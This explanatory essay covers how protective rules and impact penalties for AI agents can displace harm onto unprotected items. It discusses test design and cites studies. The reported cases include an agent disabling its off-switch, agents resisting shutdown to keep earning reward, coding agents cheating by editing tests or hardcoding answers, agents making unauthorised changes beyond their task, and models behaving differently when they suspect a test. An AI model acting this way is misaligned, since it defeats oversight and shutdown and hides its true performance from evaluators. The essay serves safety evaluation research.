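The two groups also disagree about offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete, so that it would close the door but leave the vase where it was. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest a baseline that stops the agent from undoing the consequences of reaching its goal but lets it reverse everything else. This would require a map of causes and effects in the agent's surroundings. They leave open how to handle tasks without a single goal state.

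Penalties can also discourage improvements. An agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job would be penalised for the change. Designers could penalise only losses, but Turner and colleagues also penalised gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling its off-switch, and in their tests, the agent with that penalty did disable it. Overman and Bayati's penalty also discourages improvements, since it is just as large when the overseers think an option is better than the default as when they think it is worse.

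Setting the weight is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggested starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer misses it and goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In the extreme case of the storage agent that needs all 90 units, there is no useful range. If the job is worth 2,700 to the agent after subtracting effort, a penalty above 30 per unit makes it give up, and any lower penalty leaves its behaviour unchanged. In the SafeLife task with the yellow cells, none of the four weights produced an agent that did its job and left both colours alone.

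Overman and Bayati's automatic adjustment addresses part of this objection, because nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. But the weight rises only after the agent has done harm and somebody has noticed. If an agent deletes the only copy of the backups, raising the weight afterwards won't recover them. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

The problem is worse in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. Every action then leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the agent gets a large penalty whatever it does. Lindner and colleagues note that better foresight would increase this effect, since the agent would predict more of the differences. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two exact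 futures. The agent would then not be penalized for a storm that was equally likely whether or not it acted.

They also suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer what to do. The agent at the chemical plant could then report that it was about to release two tonnes of waste, and somebody could check whether the waste was toxic. But the agent would not ask about an archive that its measure of impact had missed.

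## How can leakage from an AI constraint be tested and reduced?

Testing for leakage involves rerunning an agent with its rule switched off, which is the easy part. It is harder to give the agent realistic alternatives to what the rule protects, and to agree beforehand how bad each kind of damage would be.

### Designing the test

Testers should set the harm weights before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose weights that give the answer they want. Hours of repair work are a convenient unit because a company can add them up. Records of real incidents also help. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) grades 547 incidents involving coding agents and puts 326 of them in the two highest severity levels. But these grades only rank incidents, and calculating a leakage rate requires knowing how many minor incidents would be as bad as one critical incident.

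Each task should then contain five things. For the storage agent they might be:

- a protected item, the customer records;
- a near substitute, another team's backups, which are almost as large;
- a remote item, such as a small payroll database that the agent could damage but has little reason to touch;
- a harmless way to free space, such as deleting old installation files;
- the option to stop and report that the job is unfinished.

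The remote item, here the payroll database, helps to explain any extra harm. If damage to the backups rises but damage to the database doesn't, the agent is probably looking for a substitute. If both rise, the rule may just have confused the agent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark with much of this structure. Its 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks contain look-alike messages and linked records, and a program compares every change an agent makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change, or 4.1% when tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests are excluded. The benchmark measures side effects but not leakage, because it doesn't compare runs with and without a protective rule and it counts unauthorised changes without judging their severity.

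In a leakage test, every task runs in five versions, or arms, which differ only in the constraint:

1. no rule;
2. a blacklist that forbids harming the protected item;
3. a whitelist that allows only the harmless route;
4. an impact penalty;
5. a placebo rule, as long and as stern as the blacklist, that protects something irrelevant, such as the printer settings.

The test includes a placebo because any mention of limits might make an agent more careful. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 76 tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. When the model GLM-4.6 ran in Claude Code, it went beyond its task in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. In a more varied set of 500 tasks, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The paragraph described the task's real limits, so a placebo would show whether an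 irrelevant rule also makes agents more careful.

After each run, software compares the whole system with an earlier snapshot and records the damage to every item, whether the agent finished, and whether it stopped to ask. A log of typed commands would miss some of the damage, because agents' built-in editing tools can change files without using the command line. Qu and colleagues therefore had to record the use of those tools too.

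A leakage rate suits the blacklist arm, but total weighted harm and the number of finished tasks are fairer for comparing the arms, because each constraint covers different things. Under the whitelist, for example, the only harm outside the rule is harm to the things it permits.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 400 episodes in each arm and counts the episodes in which the agent harmed each item. These numbers are invented.

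| Arm | Protected item | Neighbour | Remote item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| Blacklist | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Placebo | 100 | 30 | 20 |

The blacklist prevents harm to the protected item in 100 episodes but adds harm to its neighbour in 40, so the leakage rate is 40%. If harm to the neighbour counts 1.5 times as much as harm to the protected item, the rate is 60%.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the neighbour's increase of 40 runs from about 20 to 60. The error in that count alone gives a range of about 20% to 60% for the leakage rate, even if everyone agrees on the weights. Halving the width of that range would take about 1,600 episodes per arm.

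The placebo in this example makes the agent slightly more careful with everything nearby. Compared with the placebo, the blacklist prevents 80 harms and adds 50, a leakage rate of about 63%. The 40% figure applies to a company whose agent has no rules, because its first rule would also bring the extra caution. A company whose agents already follow a page of rules may get little more caution from another one, so it should expect a rate closer to 63%.

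### The closest existing experiment

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used matched arms to study cheating by coding agents. Nine programming problems came with faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times in every arm, for 360 episodes per arm. Cheating was close to zero on nine other problems with sound tests.

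| Arm | Episodes with cheating | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85 | 50.6% |
| Tool for reporting faults to a person | 54 | 53.6% |
| Written policy against cheating | 35 | 53.1% |
| Both | 19 | 52.5% |

Milder shortcuts may have replaced some of the cheating. A judge model labelled certain solutions "heuristic", which Gomez treats as misaligned but doesn't count as cheating. The number of episodes with heuristic solutions but no cheating rose from about 17 with no intervention to about 31 with both interventions. Cheating fell by 66 episodes, so if the 14 additional heuristic episodes replaced cheating, they offset about 21% of the reduction. This would be a loophole rather than leakage, because both kinds of shortcut undermine the same tests, but a leakage test would use the same calculation.

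The 21% figure is very uncertain. Even if all the episodes were independent, the interval for the increase of 14 would run from about 1 to 27. They were not independent, because the same nine problems were repeated and some led to far more cheating than others. Gomez calculates that, for comparisons affected by this clustering, 360 episodes provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A company with a fixed budget should therefore write many different tasks and run each a few times. Using the same tasks in every arm also helps, because a task that leads to unusually frequent cheating then affects all the arms.

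### What could mislead

A test will find no leakage if the agent has no alternative to the blocked action, as in the office tasks that Lee and colleagues designed. Offering several alternatives and removing them one at a time would show which one the agent uses next. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a training experiment like this. The researchers copied a model that was learning to exploit its tests and continued training the copies separately, blocking two of three types of exploit in some of them. In those copies, cheating concentrated on the type that still earned a reward. Showing leakage requires comparing how often they used that exploit with how often a copy with nothing blocked used it, because the remaining exploit would account for all the cheating even if the model used it no more than before.

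The software that records harm can also fail. Qu and colleagues accepted a task only if an agent could finish it without harm and a scripted reckless agent set off more alarms than a scripted cautious one. A leakage test could add a scripted agent that obeys the rule but destroys the unprotected neighbour. If the software doesn't record that harm, the test isn't ready to use.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures this awareness by how often models mention a test unprompted and how well they can tell tests from real use when asked. Neither measure is complete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and that awareness of a test can make behaviour safer or less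 safe, depending on the model.

Suspicion of being tested distorts a leakage test most when it differs between arms. A rule that names the customer records might make the agent suspect a test. If the agent then spares the backups because it thinks it is being watched, the test will underestimate leakage. Comparing how often agents mention a test in each arm would reveal the obvious cases, and the placebo would reveal suspicion that any prominent rule arouses.

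Constraints that work through training also need to be checked with more than one kind of test. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

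They also prove that scores on a fixed set of existing answers can't show whether a bias has been removed or moved, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model produces after training. Of 30 published attempts to remove such biases, none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened. Testing an agent trained with an impact penalty therefore requires running the newly trained agent and measuring harms the penalty didn't target, not just applying the penalty to old records of the agent's behaviour.

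### Harm after the episode

Deleting a backup does no visible damage until somebody needs it. Testers can continue the simulation, make a disk fail a week later, and measure how much work the other team loses.

Testers should also follow up unfinished tasks. Suppose, in the invented example, the agents under the blacklist abandon some tasks without doing harm, and a second agent with no rule takes these over. It harms the neighbour in 20 of them and the protected item in 10. The blacklist now prevents 90 harms to the protected item and adds 60 to the neighbour, so the leakage rate rises from 40% to about 67%. The test needs the same follow-up in every arm, since agents with no rule sometimes give up too.

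Other harms build up across several systems. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that most evaluations examine either one component or the finished application, and so miss how components change each other's behaviour. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

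The storage agent could set off a similar chain. Suppose the agent, which is forbidden to delete customer records, moves the backups to an archive folder. They are safe there until an old clean-up script empties the folder that night. A test that ended with the agent's last action would record no harm.

Neumann and Singh recommend tracing data through the points where components meet and testing different combinations of components. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test how often such chains occur. They also note that different organisations control different components, so nobody may be able to see the whole chain. For example, a company can trace the effects of a deleted file through its own systems but may never learn how the loss harmed a customer.

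### Five remedies from conservation

Climate policy addresses leakage mainly through wider coverage and border charges. For an AI agent, these resemble longer blacklists and impact penalties. Balmford and colleagues propose five remedies for conservation, each of which has a counterpart for an AI agent. Most of them reduce the need for a substitute or make the substitution less harmful.

| In conservation | For the storage agent |
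|---|---|
| Report lost production and possible leakage | Report how much less space it frees, and the damage to every team's files |
| Reduce demand | Accept less free space |
| Protect places where little production will move | Put bans where the agent has little need for a substitute |
| Raise yields nearby | Supply a harmless way to free space |
| Direct production to places where it does less damage | Tell the agent what to delete instead |

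Developers have begun to report side effects. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists them alongside task completion for a range of office agents, with completion rates from 31% to 98% and side-effect rates from 2% to 44%. A buyer can use these figures to choose an agent, but detecting leakage requires comparing results under different rules. Output that doesn't fall after a rule is added is a useful warning sign. If the storage agent frees as much space after the ban as before, it has found either a harmless method or something else to delete.

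**Reducing demand** in conservation might mean combining limits on firewood collection with more efficient stoves. For an agent, it means lowering its target. In the archive example, the agent took 30 units from each archive before the ban on A. If the company lowers the target from 90 units to 60, the agent can meet it by still taking 30 each from B and C. To prevent leakage this way, the reduction has to match what the protected archive used to supply.

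Research on pressure supports this remedy indirectly. In Lee and colleagues' office tasks, pressure to finish made agents break more rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools also led agents to break more constraints. Neither result shows what happens to substitutes when the pressure eases.

Permission to stop may not be enough, either. Another arm of Gomez's experiment included a short instruction to avoid cheating and to leave the task incomplete if the agent couldn't finish it without cheating. Cheating fell from 23.6% to 16.9% of episodes overall, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash it doubled, from 11 of 45 episodes to 22. Accepting partial results also has a drawback that Balmford and colleagues recognise in conservation, where cutting demand can deprive people of things they need. If an agent leaves space uncleared that the company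 really needs, an engineer will clear it instead.

**Choosing where to put a rule** is harder. Balmford and colleagues suggest restoring places where protection would displace little production, such as tropical forests that people cut repeatedly to keep a claim on the land but never farm, or mangroves cleared for fish farms that have since closed. Similarly, a ban on deleting tiny files would be unlikely to leak. But conservation is most often needed where land is productive, and a storage agent is most likely to delete the files that free the most space. Rules that can easily be kept from leaking may therefore protect things that were in little danger.

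A company could try to reduce leakage by using agents on items that have few links to others. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the target was largely isolated, and in 22.1% when it belonged to a linked structure such as an email thread or a series of meetings. The tasks also differed in other ways, and none of them tested a protective rule, so isolation is a promising but unproven way to reduce leakage.

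**Supplying a harmless route** has the best evidence so far. In India's Spiti Valley, villagers set aside land for wild grazing animals in return for training and payments that helped them lose less livestock to snow leopards. A company could give its agent a compression tool or a small budget for extra storage. Kanchi's security agents already had a harmless route, which probably explains why the safeguards didn't stop their work.

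Gomez's reporting tool gave agents a way out of the conflict, but not a way to finish the task. With both the tool and the policy, agents filed a report in 26.4% of episodes and cheated in none of those. Agents cheated in 54 episodes with the tool alone and in 19 with both, so an agent may ignore a harmless route unless something also discourages the harmful one. Agents also received instructions that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, and the effect of that advice can't be separated from the effect of the tool in this experiment.

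Another harmless option is for the agent to ask a person first. Qu and colleagues compared four coding agents, each running on the same three models. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went beyond its task in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the other three. It also completed slightly more tasks than they did. The products differ in other ways too, but nothing in the comparison suggests that caution has to reduce the number of tasks completed.

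Like higher farm yields, this remedy can backfire if it makes the activity more attractive. A company with an easy clean-up tool might run it every night instead of once a month, and each run has a small chance of causing an accident.

**Directing the agent to a less harmful substitute** is an option if designers accept that some displacement will happen. Conservationists do something similar when they raise yields in a low-risk region to replace lost crops. Balmford and colleagues would subtract any damage in that region from the project's benefits. The storage agent could have a ranked list: exact duplicates first, then temporary files that software can regenerate, then old installation files.

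None of the experiments above tested such a list, but a sixth arm could do so by adding it to the blacklist. Suppose that, in the invented example, the neighbour's count returned to 40 and the agent instead deleted listed files in 60 episodes, with each episode doing a tenth as much harm as losing the protected item. The leakage rate would fall from 40% to 6%.
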